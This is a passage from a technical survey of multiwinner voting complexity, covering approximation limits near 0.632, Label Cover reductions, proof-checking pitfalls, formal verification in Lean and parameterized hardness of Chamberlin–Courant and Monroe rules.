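The greedy method does not reach these higher ratios in general. Barman and colleagues show this for the rule that counts each voter's first $L$ approved members. They make $L$ copies of every candidate and multiply the number of seats by $L$, so the greedy method can choose each of its earlier picks $L$ times. In the eight-voter example, with two copies of each candidate and four seats, it may elect both copies of $c$ and both copies of $a$, scoring 12 of a possible 16 points. This ratio is 0.75, as before, and it falls towards 0.632 with more seats.

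### Where the Poisson variable comes from

A different algorithm reaches the Poisson ratio. It first solves an easier problem in which candidates can be fractionally elected. Each candidate $c$ gets a share $x_c$ between 0 and 1, and the shares add up to $k$. A voter whose approved candidates have a total share of $y$ contributes $\varphi(y)$, where $\varphi$ is linear between consecutive whole numbers. This problem is a linear program, so it can be solved in polynomial time. Its optimum is at least the best committee's score because every committee is a special case with shares of 0 and 1.

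In Example B with Chamberlin–Courant, the fractional optimum is 5.5, reached by giving every candidate a share of 1/2. Voter 6, who approves only $c_4$, contributes 1/2, and the other five voters contribute 1 each. The best actual committee scores 5.

The next step is to compute the expected score if each candidate were elected independently with probability equal to its share. In Example B, voters 1, 2, 3 and 5 each approve two candidates and have a representative with probability 3/4. Voter 4 approves three and has one with probability 7/8, and voter 6 has one with probability 1/2. The expected score is 4.375. Pipage rounding then shifts shares between pairs of candidates, never lowering the expected score, until every share is 0 or 1. The resulting committee has exactly $k$ members and scores at least 4.375. Scores are whole numbers and the optimum here is 5, so the committee scores 5.

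The loss depends on how thinly the shares are spread. When a voter's approved candidates have a total share of 1, the voter is certain to have a representative if one candidate holds all of it. If ten candidates hold 1/10 each, the probability is $1 - 0.9^{10} = 0.651$, and if a hundred hold 1/100 each, it is 0.634. As the number of candidates grows, the probability approaches the Poisson value, 0.632. Barman, Fawzi and Fermé prove that the Poisson variable is always the worst case. It varies more than any sum of independent yes-or-no events with the same mean, and when weights never rise, more variation lowers the expected contribution.

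### The lower bound from Label Cover

To show that no fast method does better, one has to build elections in which a committee either fits together perfectly or overlaps as if its members were chosen at random. The basic device is a set of partitions of the voters. With four voters, there are three ways to split them into two pairs:

- $\{1,2\}$ and $\{3,4\}$
- $\{1,3\}$ and $\{2,4\}$
- $\{1,4\}$ and $\{2,3\}$

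Suppose each pair of voters is the set of supporters of one candidate, each row is a partition of the four voters into two pairs, and there are two seats. Two candidates from the same row represent all four voters, while two from different rows share a supporter and represent only three. With more voters and partitions into $h$ parts, the partitions can be chosen so that $h$ parts from different partitions represent only about $1 - (1 - 1/h)^h$ of the voters, a fraction that approaches 0.632 as $h$ grows. Under PAV, the two committees in the small example score 4 and 3.5, a ratio of 0.875, and for large $h$ the ratio falls to 0.797.

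The reduction then needs a hard problem that determines which parts a committee can combine. In Label Cover, each vertex of a network gets one label from a fixed list, and each constraint links $h$ vertices and maps their labels to colors. The constraint is strongly satisfied if all $h$ colors agree and weakly satisfied if at least two do. It is NP-hard to distinguish instances where some labeling strongly satisfies every constraint from instances where no labeling weakly satisfies more than a tiny fraction of the constraints.

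Barman, Fawzi and Fermé turn this into an election as follows.

- Each constraint has its own block of voters, with a copy of the same partitions, one for each color.
- There is a candidate for every pair of a vertex and a label, and there are as many seats as vertices.
- If a vertex is the $j$-th vertex of a constraint, the candidate for one of its labels gets approvals in that block from the $j$-th part of the partition for the label's color.

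If a labeling strongly satisfies every constraint, the corresponding candidates form $h$ parts of a single partition in every block, so every voter approves exactly one committee member. If no labeling weakly satisfies more than a few constraints, a committee with one label per vertex combines parts of different partitions in almost every block. Its Chamberlin–Courant score is then about 0.632 of the maximum.

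A committee could also elect several labels for one vertex and none for another, so the proof has to show that this doesn't raise the score. The average number of parts per block is still $h$, and because of diminishing returns, an uneven distribution doesn't help. To score noticeably more, a committee would need many blocks in which a limited number of parts include two from the same partition. Choosing a random elected label for each vertex would then weakly satisfy too many constraints.

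When the minimum in the ratio is at some $x > 1$, the proof replaces each partition with a collection of sets that together contain every voter $x$ times. The number of seats won by a voter's approved candidates in a mismatched block then behaves like a Poisson variable with mean $x$. The same variable appears in the algorithm, so the hardness bound matches the algorithm's guarantee.

### What the bounds assume

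The first proof of the limit for $L \ge 2$, by Barman and colleagues in 2019, relied on the Unique Games Conjecture, not just P ≠ NP. They could not follow Feige's route through set cover, because requiring every element to be covered $L$ times is as hard to approximate as ordinary set cover. Adding $L-1$ sets that contain every element removes the difference between values of $L$. They instead reduced directly from a version of Unique Games, a problem similar to Label Cover in which one vertex's label fixes its neighbor's. The conjecture holds that it is NP-hard to tell almost satisfiable Unique Games instances from almost unsatisfiable ones.

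For PAV and similar rules, Dudycz and colleagues proved a tight bound based on Label Cover, which is known to be NP-hard. Their theorem requires $w_i w_{i+2} \ge w_{i+1}^2$ for every $i$, which fails for the weights 1, 1, 0, 0, …. The 2020 proof by Barman, Fawzi and Fermé removed this condition, so every bound in the table above needs only P ≠ NP. The 2019 proof relied on the Unique Games Conjecture, but it now also needs only P ≠ NP because the conjecture has been proved. OpenAI released the proof on 6 October 2026, with a version for the proof checker Lean, as Scott Aaronson reported that month in *The Mathocalypse*.

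Another group of results, on approximation methods for small $k$ that are much faster than trying every committee, has lost its support. Barman, Fawzi and Fermé show that no such method can beat the Poisson ratio under the Gap Exponential Time Hypothesis, and Chingoma and colleagues cite a similar result by Pasin Manurangsi for Chamberlin–Courant. The hypothesis is that no method with $2^{o(n)}$ steps can distinguish satisfiable 3-SAT formulas from those in which every assignment violates a fixed fraction of the clauses. OpenAI's new method for 3-SAT, which refuted the ordinary exponential-time hypothesis, does this. *Near-Tight Algorithms for the Chamberlin-Courant and Thiele Voting Rules* concludes from these bounds that one should not expect an approximation scheme, that is, a method for every ratio below 1, even if the running time may depend arbitrarily on $k$. That conclusion still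 holds for polynomial-time methods if P ≠ NP, but the question is open again for slower methods whose running time may depend arbitrarily on $k$.

### Counting dissatisfaction instead of satisfaction

A ratio of 0.632 can still allow a poor result. Skowron, Faliszewski and Slinko point out that, with Borda utilities, voters might get representatives they prefer to only about 63% of the candidates, even if another committee gives everyone their first choice. We could instead minimize the total misrepresentation (also called dissatisfaction) used in the Borda proof for Monroe's rule. A method that kept this total within a constant factor of the minimum would have to find a committee that gives everyone their first choice whenever one exists, because the minimum is then 0.

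With approval ballots, the original reduction from X3C already rules out a polynomial-time approximation within any finite ratio, unless P = NP. In that reduction, the total being minimized can reach 0 exactly when an exact cover exists. An algorithm with a finite ratio would have to find a committee with total 0 whenever there is one, and so would solve X3C.

When voters rank the candidates, Skowron, Faliszewski and Slinko prove that no polynomial-time algorithm approximates the dissatisfaction under Chamberlin–Courant within any constant ratio $r$ unless P = NP. They reduce from vertex cover, with one voter per edge. Each vertex gets a block of $rn$ candidates, where $n$ is the number of edges, and one of them is its main candidate. A voter ranks the main candidates of the edge's two endpoints first, then the rest of the second endpoint's block, then everyone else. If $K$ vertices cover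 all the edges, electing their main candidates gives every voter a representative in one of the top two positions, so the total dissatisfaction is at most $n$. Electing any candidate in a block counts as choosing its vertex, so if no such cover exists, every committee of size $K$ misses both endpoints of some edge. That edge's voter then ranks a whole block above their representative, which adds more than $rn$ to the dissatisfaction.

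For example, take the cycle on five vertices, with three seats and $r = 10$. Each block has 50 candidates, so there are 250 in total. Suppose each voter ranks the lower-numbered endpoint first, and the voter for the edge between vertices 4 and 5 ranks the main candidate of vertex 1 directly after the block.

| Committee (main candidates) | Total dissatisfaction | Total Borda utility |
|---|---|---|
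| Vertices 1, 3, 4 | 1 | 1,244 |
| Vertices 1, 2, 3 | 51 | 1,194 |

The second committee misses one edge. Its dissatisfaction is 51 times the minimum, yet it has 96% of the best Borda utility. Dissatisfaction and utility always add up to $5 \times 249 = 1{,}245$, so they rank all committees in the same order. Longer blocks can make the dissatisfaction ratio arbitrarily large, but the utility ratio stays near 96%. The block that separates the neglected voter from their representative contains only a fifth of the candidates, so the voter still prefers the representative to almost four fifths of them.

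For Monroe's rule, they reduce from X3C and use dummies instead of copies. Each voter ranks the sets that contain their element first, then all the dummies, then the other sets. The order of the dummies differs between voters, so each dummy is near the top for only two voters. Every committee member must represent three voters, so electing a dummy gives at least one voter a very low-ranked representative. In Example A with $r = 2$, there are 72 dummies, and $\{c_1, c_2\}$ has a total dissatisfaction of at most 12. In Example B, every committee has a total dissatisfaction above 24. The result holds even if a method may elect a constant factor more members than there are seats and let their shares of voters vary by the same factor.

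### Close to perfect under Borda utilities

Skowron, Faliszewski and Slinko give an approximation scheme for Chamberlin–Courant with total Borda utility. The method picks a number $x$ and builds the committee greedily, each time adding the candidate ranked in the top $x$ by the largest number of voters who still lack a representative. Each of these voters has $x$ top places, spread over at most $m$ candidates, so some candidate is in the top $x$ of at least a fraction $x/m$ of them. After $K$ rounds, at most a fraction $(1 - x/m)^K$ of the voters still lack a representative.

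The best choice of $x$ balances the two kinds of loss. Let $w$ be the number with $w e^w = K$ and set $x = mw/K$. Then at most a fraction $e^{-w} = w/K$ of the voters have no committee member in the top fraction $w/K$ of their ranking, and the committee reaches at least $1 - 2w/K$ of the best score. With 100 seats, $w$ is about 3.4, so the guarantee is 93%, and for any ballots at least 96.6% of the voters have a representative in the top 3.4% of their ranking. The guarantee approaches 100% as $K$ grows, and for small $K$ one can try every committee.

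This is why the gap in the Borda hardness proofs had to be so small. With approval ballots, a voter may value only one or two candidates, so the pigeonhole argument does not apply. Skowron and colleagues call utilities non-finicky if every voter gives a high utility to a sizeable share of the candidates, which holds for approval ballots when every voter approves enough of them. If each voter approves at least a tenth of the candidates, each step of the greedy algorithm represents at least a tenth of the remaining voters, and 50 seats are enough to represent more than 99% of all voters. Feige's threshold therefore depends on voters approving only a small share of the candidates.

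Monroe's rule with Borda utilities is harder because the members' equal shares limit how many voters a popular candidate can represent. The simple greedy method assigns each new member to the $n/K$ remaining voters who like them most, and it reaches at least

$$1 - \frac{K-1}{2(m-1)} - \frac{1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/K}{K}$$

of the best score. For the Polish parliament, with 460 seats and about 6,000 candidates, this is about 0.95. It is weak when the seats are nearly as many as the candidates. Combined with random sampling, which works well in that case, the method guarantees about 0.715 overall.

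A rule that is NP-hard to compute exactly may still be easy to approximate. The rule that ignores only each voter's least liked committee member, for example, is NP-hard with both kinds of ballot. Skowron and colleagues show that the $k$ candidates with the highest total utility reach at least $(k-1)/k$ of the optimal score, since dropping the smallest of $k$ utilities removes at most $1/k$ of a voter's total. With 100 seats, that committee scores within 1% of the optimum.

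### The worst-off voter

The approximation scheme leaves a few voters with poor representatives, and these voters determine a committee's score if we judge it by its worst-off voter. For approval ballots, the reduction from set cover rules out every approximation ratio. With rankings, a voter gets some utility from any representative except their last choice, so a proof has to make the worst-off voter's utility small compared with what they would get from a good committee.

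For Monroe's rule, Skowron, Faliszewski and Slinko do this by adding dummy candidates, each the first choice of three extra voters who rank all the real candidates last. There are enough seats for all the dummies and $q$ real candidates. If a dummy represents a voter from the X3C instance, one of the extra voters must be represented by a real candidate. For $r = 1/2$, Examples A and B need only seven dummies, which makes 27 voters, 11 candidates and nine seats. In Example A, some committee gives every voter a utility of at least 8. In Example B, every committee leaves someone with at most 3, less than half as much. The same construction works for every constant ratio, so no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee one unless P = NP.

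Under Chamberlin–Courant, this trick fails because one good dummy can represent any number of voters. Skowron, Faliszewski and Slinko instead replace each element's voter with a group of voters who order the dummies differently, so that whichever $K$ dummies a committee contains, some voter in the group ranks all of them near the bottom. The group needs $\binom{\lceil 2/r \rceil K}{K}$ voters. For $r = 1/2$ that is 28 voters when $K = 2$, but about 848 million when $K = 10$. The translation is therefore polynomial only if $K$ is fixed, which weakens the conclusion. A method with a constant ratio would give an algorithm for set cover whose running time depends on $K$ only through a separate factor, and most researchers doubt that such an algorithm exists.

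### Weights that rise

When weights rise, a voter's second approved member can add more to a committee's score than the first, and the greedy guarantee no longer holds. For example, the rule with weights $0, 1, 0, \dots$ counts only each voter's second-best member. If the voters are the edges of a graph and approve their endpoints, a committee scores one point for each edge with both ends inside it. On the cycle with five vertices, the committee $\{1,2,3\}$ scores 2, while the vertex cover $\{1,3,4\}$ scores 1.

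Maximizing this score is the densest-k-subgraph problem, which asks for $k$ vertices with as many edges between them as possible. Skowron and colleagues show that any approximation ratio achievable for this rule, or for any rule whose weights are zero up to some fixed position, is also achievable for densest-k-subgraph. The best method they know of for that problem may fall short of the optimum by a factor of roughly $n^{1/4}$ on graphs with $n$ vertices. Subhash Khot ruled out an approximation scheme for the problem, and others ruled out every constant ratio under less standard assumptions.

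The rule that counts only each voter's least-preferred committee member is even harder to approximate. With approval ballots, it counts the voters who approve the entire committee. Skowron and colleagues show that no polynomial-time algorithm guarantees much more than a fraction $1/n$ of the best score, unless 3-SAT can be solved in about $2^{n^{3/4}}$ steps. OpenAI's method is still much slower than that, so it does not affect this result.

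Rules with rising weights can still have good approximation methods. Hurwicz weights count a voter's best member with weight $\lambda$ and the worst with weight $1 - \lambda$. Any method that approximates Chamberlin–Courant with ratio $r$ achieves ratio $\lambda r$ here, because it handles the best-member term, which has weight $\lambda$, and ignores the rest. For $\lambda = 0.9$ and approval ballots, the ratio is about 0.57.

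Chingoma and colleagues find a similar contrast between two ways of representing cohesive groups. One objective counts the candidates with at least $n/k$ supporters who all approve a single committee member. The greedy method achieves 0.632 of the optimum, and no fast method does better unless P = NP. The other objective lets different members represent different supporters of the same candidate, which is easier to satisfy but harder to approximate. A group counts only when every voter in it has a representative, so adding one member may not help until another joins. No fast method achieves a constant ratio if the Small Set Expansion Hypothesis, a relative of the Unique Games Conjecture, holds.

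### Quotas bring back the 0.632 limit

The approximation scheme for Borda utilities relies on being free to elect any candidate whom many voters rank fairly high. Celis, Huang and Vishnoi (2018), in *Multiwinner Voting with Fairness Constraints*, restrict that freedom by dividing the candidates into groups, for example by gender or party, and setting a minimum and maximum number of seats for each.

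The proof needs only two groups of candidates. Starting from a maximum coverage instance with $n$ elements and $m$ sets, it creates $m$ real candidates and $nm^2 - m$ dummies. Each voter ranks the real candidates they approve first, then the dummies, then the other real candidates. The quotas give all $k$ seats to real candidates and none to dummies. A voter who approves a committee member then contributes almost $nm^2$ points and any other voter contributes almost nothing, so the score is nearly proportional to the number of covered elements. Feige's gap therefore carries over, so no polynomial-time method has an approximation ratio above 0.632 unless P = NP.

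In our two examples, this gives 96 candidates, 92 of them dummies. The committee $\{c_1, c_2\}$ scores 570 in Example A and 477 in Example B. The ratio is 0.84, close to the fraction of voters the committee represents in Example B, which is five out of six. Without the quotas, we could elect $c_1$ and one dummy in Example B. If all voters rank that dummy first among the dummies, this committee scores 564, or 99% of the maximum.

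The proof's quotas exclude almost every candidate, the opposite of a diversity rule's purpose, so it doesn't show that good committees are hard to find under typical quotas. Celis and colleagues also show that 0.632 is still achievable if no candidate belongs to more than one group. If candidates can belong to three groups, such as a gender, a party and a region, it is NP-hard even to decide whether any committee meets all the quotas.

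## Checking a hardness proof

Senellart and Gnatenko (2026), in *Descriptive Complexity in Lean*, found that 475 of the 4,795 theoretical computer science papers posted to arXiv in 2025 announce a new hardness or completeness result. Hardly anyone checks such proofs by computer, so referees and readers have to check them. Janičić (2025), in *A SAT-based Approach for Specification, Analysis, and Justification of Reductions*, lists the usual mistakes: reducing in the wrong direction, proving only one of the two implications, and forgetting to show that the problem is in NP. Proofs about committees can go wrong in a few more ways, mostly because of dummies and ties.

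### Reading the proof in order

A referee should first check the direction of the reduction. A sound proof takes an arbitrary instance of the known hard problem and builds an election from it, so a construction that opens with "given an election" probably goes the wrong way. The source problem must also be hard in the exact version that the proof uses. Exact cover by sets of three (X3C) is hard, but with sets of two it is a matching problem and therefore easy. The construction also must not use the solution. An instruction such as "add a voter for each set in the cover" is a mistake, because nobody knows the cover when building the election.

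The two implications come next, and the one from elections back to covers needs more attention. The usual mistake in proving it is to start from "the committee that corresponds to the cover" instead of an arbitrary committee that reaches the threshold. If we set the Chamberlin–Courant threshold in our examples to 5 instead of 6, the exact cover in Example A still reaches it, so the first implication still holds. But five committees in Example B also reach it, so the second implication fails. The plain translation from set cover to PAV fails in the same direction.

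The next check is that the numbers of voters and candidates, and the number of digits in every utility and threshold, are polynomial in the size of the source instance. A binomial coefficient or a power with the committee size in the exponent is a warning sign. The Nash rule's threshold of $2^{3q}$ is fine because it has only about $3q$ binary digits, but $2^q$ copies of a voter or a Borda gap of $2^q$ would require exponentially many voters or candidates. If the rule's weights change with the committee size, the reduction must also compute them in polynomial time, which Skowron and colleagues assume is possible.

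Every dummy needs an argument that forces it into or out of the committee, and proofs often have the word "clearly" in place of that argument. For a threshold question, it is enough that *some* best committee has the right form, but if the question is whether a particular candidate wins, *every* best committee must have it. Sonar and colleagues state the stronger version as a separate lemma. In one of their Chamberlin–Courant constructions, $n+2$ copies of a single ballot force a dummy into every best committee, and no best committee contains any of a second group of dummies. They leave out the proof for lack of space, so a referee would have to supply it. *Robustness Among Multiwinner Voting Rules* (2017) uses a numerical argument, in which a planted committee has total dissatisfaction $\Delta$ and most of the unwanted committees have more than $2\Delta$.

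Under Thiele rules, adding a member never lowers the score, so a proof can replace "at most $K$ sets" with "exactly $k$ members" without comment. Under Monroe's rule an extra member can lower the score, so a proof that makes this replacement without justifying it has a gap.

Ties don't affect a threshold question, but they can affect whether a particular committee wins. In Example B, Aziz and colleagues' planted PAV committee $W$ wins only because the tie-break favors it. With the opposite tie-break, $W$ loses in both examples and the proof fails. A careful proof therefore states the tie-breaking rule or leaves a margin. In the 2017 robustness proof, the planted committee ties for first place in yes-instances. In no-instances it beats every other committee by at least 4, and a single swap of neighboring candidates on one ballot can't overcome that margin.

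A proof of NP-completeness must also show that every yes-answer has evidence that can be checked in polynomial time. *Participation Incentives in Approval-Based Committee Elections* (2023) claims only NP-hardness for deciding whether a voter can gain by abstaining, because nobody knows how to check the natural evidence, the election results with and without the voter, in polynomial time.

### Two consistency tests

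A referee can often find a mistake without following the construction at all. One way is to put top-k in place of the rule. For a Thiele rule, this means setting all the weights to 1. In Examples A and B every pair then scores 6, so both instances reach the threshold and the reduction no longer separates them. A sound proof must therefore contain a step that fails for top-k. In the X3C proof for PAV, it is the step where a voter who approves two members contributes less than 2, which needs $w_2 < 1$. If no step fails, the proof would also show that top-k is NP-hard, although sorting solves it. (The test doesn't work when items have costs, because maximizing total utility is then NP-hard itself.)

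The other test is to check whether the construction produces only elections that are known to be easy. If it turns every X3C instance into an election with two seats, then trying all pairs of candidates would solve X3C in polynomial time and prove P = NP. An error in the proof is much more likely. The same applies to a construction that gives each candidate at most two approvals under a Thiele rule, or that produces single-peaked rankings for a rule with non-increasing weights.

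Before using an easy case to reject a hardness proof, a checker has to make sure that the case covers the problem in the proof. Imber and colleagues prove hardness with only two seats, and their proof is fine because the difficulty lies in how the undecided voters might complete their ballots. Similarly, the fair knapsack problem is hard with two voters, but only if the utilities are very large.

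### A flawed proof

The following argument is invented, but it contains a common mistake.

*Claim.* It is NP-hard to decide whether $k$ committee members can represent every voter, even if each candidate has at most two approvals.

*Proof.* Given such an election, create an element for each voter and, for each candidate, a set of the voters who approve that candidate. A committee represents every voter exactly when its sets cover all the elements. Set cover is NP-complete, so the voting problem is NP-hard.

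The proof passes most of the checks. Both implications hold, the translation is fast, it uses no dummies or large numbers, and ties don't matter. The difference between "exactly $k$" and "at most $k$" is harmless, because extra members never leave a voter without a representative. But the translation turns an election into a covering problem, which is the wrong direction. The mistake also shows up in the comparison with easy cases, since a matching algorithm solves the problem when each candidate has at most two approvals.

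A reduction from the voting problem to set cover proves that the voting problem is no harder than set cover, so a program for set cover can also solve the voting problem. This doesn't show that the voting problem is hard, because set cover is NP-complete and every problem in NP reduces to it, including easy ones such as the threshold question for top-k.

We can try to repair the proof by reversing the translation. Without the limit on approvals this works, because every family of sets comes from some election, and the result is the correct proof from set cover. With the limit, elections produce only families whose sets have at most two elements, and set cover is easy for those families. Writing the rule as an integer program leads to the same mistake, which is harder to repair. The integer programs that come from elections have a special form, so the hardness of integer programming in general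 doesn't carry over to them.

### Testing every small instance

A program can test a reduction from X3C on every instance with six elements by checking that the best committee score reaches the threshold exactly when the family of triples has an exact cover. Six elements give 20 possible triples, and so $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, families. The reduction turns each family into an election with two seats, at most 20 candidates and at most 190 committees. Over all the families this comes to about 50 million committees, which a laptop can score in minutes.

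The test also needs enough no-instances. The 20 triples form ten complementary pairs, such as $\{1,2,3\}$ and $\{4,5,6\}$, and a family has an exact cover exactly when it contains both halves of some pair. A family without an exact cover contains the first half, the second half or neither from each pair, so there are $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ such families, only 5.6% of the total. If we run the test with top-k in place of PAV, all the yes-instances still pass, and the mistake shows up in 59,028 of the no-instances. The other 21 have fewer candidates than seats, a case that a construction has to treat separately. A test on only 20 random families has a 31% chance of missing the mistake. Zhang's *Karp* documents a programming language for writing reductions and testing them on random instances. The risk of missing a mistake is a reason to generate many no-instances on purpose in such tests.

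A reduction can pass the test on all million families on six elements and still be wrong. Hemaspaandra and colleagues' proof about adding voters to an approval election needs its registered voters only when there are nine or more elements, so a version that left them out would pass every test with six. Testing every family on nine elements isn't feasible, because there are $2^{84}$ of them. The test also doesn't check whether a reduction is fast, so a program that searches for a cover and then prints Example A or Example B accordingly would pass every time.

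A failed test on a small instance may also be harmless. The sets $\{1,2,4\}$, $\{2,3,5\}$, $\{3,4,6\}$, $\{1,4,5\}$, $\{2,5,6\}$ and $\{1,3,6\}$ form an instance of restricted X3C with no exact cover. But in Faliszewski, Slinko and Talmon's construction for committees of variable size, the first two sets score 42, which meets the threshold. Their theorem still holds because the proof assumes more than 39 elements, and this instance has six.

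Janičić checks reductions on larger instances with a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true. One of his examples is the reduction from clique, the problem of finding $k$ vertices in a graph that are all connected to each other, to vertex cover. A set of vertices is a clique exactly when the remaining vertices form a vertex cover of the complement graph, meaning that they touch all its edges. The complement graph has edges exactly where the original has none. The solver looks for a counterexample, which is a graph and a set of vertices for which only one of these conditions holds. For $k = 20$, it showed in about two seconds that no graph with 50 vertices gives a counterexample.

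This works because the solutions of the two problems correspond one to one. In the reduction from 3-SAT to coloring a graph with three colors, extra vertices break the correspondence, and Janičić checks only that every colorable graph comes from a satisfiable formula. For 10 variables and 15 clauses, this check took 42 seconds. Dummy candidates would also break the correspondence in elections. In Example B, with ranked ballots and three seats, the committee of $c_1$, $c_2$ and a dummy reached the threshold without hitting every ballot. A solver would report this committee as a counterexample, although the reduction is correct.

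### Corrections in print

Hemaspaandra and colleagues published a correction to an algorithm, not a hardness proof, in their work on approval voting. The chair splits the voters into two groups, and the winners of each group, including tied ones, go on to a final. The algorithm decides whether the chair can split the voters so that a given candidate does not win. It first rejects cases in which the chair cannot succeed, but the original condition mishandled quantities equal to zero, so it also rejected some cases in which the chair could succeed.

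No comparable correction seems to have appeared for a hardness proof about a committee rule. However, a small example is enough to reveal the misprints in Skowron and colleagues' number of fillers and in the bonus $\Delta$ that Elkind and Ismaili use to test whether every voter can get at least $z$. Suppose three voters fill one seat, the only candidate is worth 5, 5 and 0 to them, and $z = 1$. The printed bonus is 5, so the candidate scores 20 and passes the threshold of 15, although the third voter gets nothing. With the right bonus of 15, the candidate scores 40 and fails to reach the threshold of 45.

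Proofs in other fields have had more serious mistakes. In *Verification of NP-hardness Reduction Functions for Exact Lattice Problems*, Kreuzer and Nipkow (2023) checked several published proofs with Isabelle, a proof assistant that accepts a proof only if every step follows. One of them, from a textbook, reduces subset sum (do some of the given numbers add up to a target?) to the problem of finding a short vector among all whole-number combinations of given vectors. For the single number 3 and the target 1, the answer is no. The construction gives the vectors $(3c, 2)$ and $(c, 1)$ with $c > 1$. Subtracting the first from three times the second gives $(0,1)$, which is short enough to make the answer yes. The textbook's argument considered only combinations in which the last vector has coefficient $-1$, so it missed other solutions, as a committee proof does if it ignores dummies.

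Another proof, from a 1981 report, needed a large constant but defined it using a sum in which positive and negative numbers could cancel. For the numbers 1 and $-1$, the constant was only 1. Fixing the constant required both absolute values and a further factor. Kreuzer and Nipkow repaired the proof, so the theorem that finding short vectors is hard, with length measured by the largest entry, still stands. Their formal proofs cover both implications, but they argue only informally that the translations are fast.

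### Formal proofs of the covering problems

Running time is the awkward part of formalizing hardness proofs. *Mechanising Complexity Theory* (Gäher and Kunze, 2021) uses the proof assistant Coq to verify the Cook–Levin theorem, which says that SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be satisfied, is NP-complete. Every later NP-hardness proof ultimately rests on this theorem. In Isabelle, another proof assistant, the poly-reductions project has formalized reductions among 26 problems, including all 21 on Karp's list, but it assumes a step in the proof that SAT is hard.

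Senellart and Gnatenko's library in Lean has no such gap. It contains complete proofs that Karp's 21 problems are NP-complete, among them set cover, exact cover, hitting set and vertex cover. Senellart and Gnatenko describe each translation with logical formulas, which guarantees that it runs in polynomial time without their having to count steps. Adding a problem takes a median of 869 lines. Three-dimensional matching, also on Karp's list, is the special case of X3C in which the elements are divided into three equal groups and every set contains one element from each, so the hardness of X3C follows immediately. The library has no voting rules yet, but approval Chamberlin–Courant should be a short addition, since the reduction from set cover only renames elements as voters and sets as candidates.

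A proof assistant doesn't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Senellart and Gnatenko left some other projects out of their comparison because the main theorems were trivially true or relied on undefined complexity classes. They also warn that a formal problem may be hard only because of malformed inputs. In a voting problem, a malformed input could be a ballot that ranks the same candidate twice.

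AI systems now write much of the formal code. Claude helped write the Lean library. *Finding most likely Delaunay triangulations of imprecise points is NP-hard* (de Castro, 2026) proves new hardness results about triangulating points whose positions are uncertain. Codex and Claude wrote the formal version under de Castro's direction, and Lean has checked every numbered result. The proofs take as known that their two source problems, subset sum and a version of independent set, are hard. The referee of such a paper mainly has to check that these premises are established results and that the formal statements match the theorems in the text.

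## Which elections are hard in practice

An election office only needs a method that works on its own election, which has a known number of seats and candidates and whose ballots may follow a pattern. Some such elections are easy to count exactly, even under rules that are NP-hard in general.

### Few seats or few candidates

The simplest exact method is to try every committee. With 100 candidates there are about 75 million committees of five. Scoring one of them under Chamberlin–Courant for 10,000 voters takes 50,000 lookups in the utility table, so a computer that does a billion lookups per second finishes in about an hour. For ten seats the same program would take 55 years. For fifty seats there are about $10^{29}$ committees, which is too many for any computer to try.

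A small number of candidates also limits the work. With 30 candidates, there are at most 155 million possible committees, which happens when there are 15 seats. An ordinary laptop can count a town council election of that size if the rule lets it score each committee quickly.

Under Monroe's rule each committee takes more work, because the program must find the best balanced assignment. Monroe suggested first giving every voter their favorite member, then moving the voters who lose least from members with too many voters to members with too few. Procaccia and colleagues show that a simple version of this can run forever. Suppose three voters elect a committee of three, and all of them like the second and third members equally and dislike the first. If the second member has two voters and the third has one, the move with the smallest loss takes a voter from the second to the third. The third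 then has too many, and the move with the smallest loss takes the voter back.

They solve a transportation problem instead, which means shipping goods from sources to destinations at the lowest total cost. Each voter is a source with one unit, and each member is a destination that must receive $\lfloor n/k \rfloor$ units. Assigning a voter to a member costs the voter's misrepresentation by that member. If $k$ doesn't divide $n$, an extra destination takes the remaining voters, each at the cost of their favorite member. In the election from the first section where five voters approve only $a$ and two approve only $c$, each member gets three voters and the extra destination gets one. The cheapest plan costs 1, because one of the $a$-voters has to go to $c$. Standard network methods find such a plan in polynomial time, so Monroe's rule also takes polynomial time for every fixed $k$.

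### When the running time depends on the committee size

The section on covering problems compared the $m^k$ steps for trying all committees with methods in which $k$ affects only a separate factor. With 100 candidates, 10,000 voters and ten seats, a method that took $2^k \times n \times m$ steps would finish in about a second, while trying all committees would take 55 years. Complexity theorists call a problem fixed-parameter tractable for $k$ if some method solves it in $f(k)$ times a polynomial number of steps. The function $f$ may grow arbitrarily fast, but the polynomial must be the same for every $k$.

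A reduction can provide evidence against such a method only if the new instance's parameter depends solely on the old instance's parameter. The reduction from clique to vertex cover in the previous section fails this condition. It turns the search for a clique of five vertices in a 50-vertex graph into one for a vertex cover of 45, so a fast method for finding small vertex covers doesn't help find small cliques.

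The direct encoding of hitting set as an approval election meets the condition because $k$ stays the same. A fixed-parameter method for Chamberlin–Courant would therefore give one for hitting set. Betzler and colleagues extend this to Monroe's rule by adding voters who can fill up any member's share, as in their proof for rankings. Hitting set is complete for the class W[2], and most researchers believe that no W[2]-complete problem is fixed-parameter tractable. According to Lassota and Sornat, every Thiele rule except top-k is hard for the smaller class W[1], so these rules are also believed not to be fixed-parameter tractable.

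Researchers used to count the exponential-time hypothesis as strong evidence that the problems in W[1] are not all fixed-parameter tractable, because the hypothesis would be false if they were. OpenAI's new method for 3-SAT has since refuted the hypothesis, so the belief that they are not all tractable is now an assumption without that support. The refutation doesn't show that they are tractable, since the hypothesis can be false even if they aren't.

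The number of voters can also be small. In that case, an algorithm for Chamberlin–Courant or Monroe can try every way of splitting the voters into $k$ groups that each share a representative. For nine voters and three seats there are 3,025 ways. Matching the groups to candidates is then easy.

| What is small | Approval ballots | Borda utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Number of candidates | Fixed-parameter tractable | Fixed-parameter tractable |
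| Number of voters | Fixed-parameter tractable | Fixed-parameter tractable |
| Committee size | Probably not | Probably not |
| Total misrepresentation | NP-hard even when it must be 0 | Polynomial for each fixed value, but probably not fixed-parameter tractable |
| Committee size and total misrepresentation | Probably not | Fixed-parameter tractable |

Betzler and colleagues proved everything in this table except the second half of one entry. Their method for Borda utilities with a fixed allowance $R$, which the section on ranked ballots described, has an exponent that grows with $R$, and they left open whether this is necessary. Chen and Roy (2022), in *Parameterized Intractability for Multi-Winner Election under the Chamberlin-Courant Rule*, showed that a fixed-parameter method would also find cliques. Their reduction looks for a clique of $h$ vertices in a graph and builds this election:

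- Each vertex has one voter, who ranks a dummy first and the vertex's own candidate second.
- Each edge has $2h$ voters, who all rank the edge's candidate first. Half of them rank one endpoint second, and half rank the other.
- From third place on, each ballot has a long block of blockers, so a voter with a representative from below second place would use up too much of the allowance.

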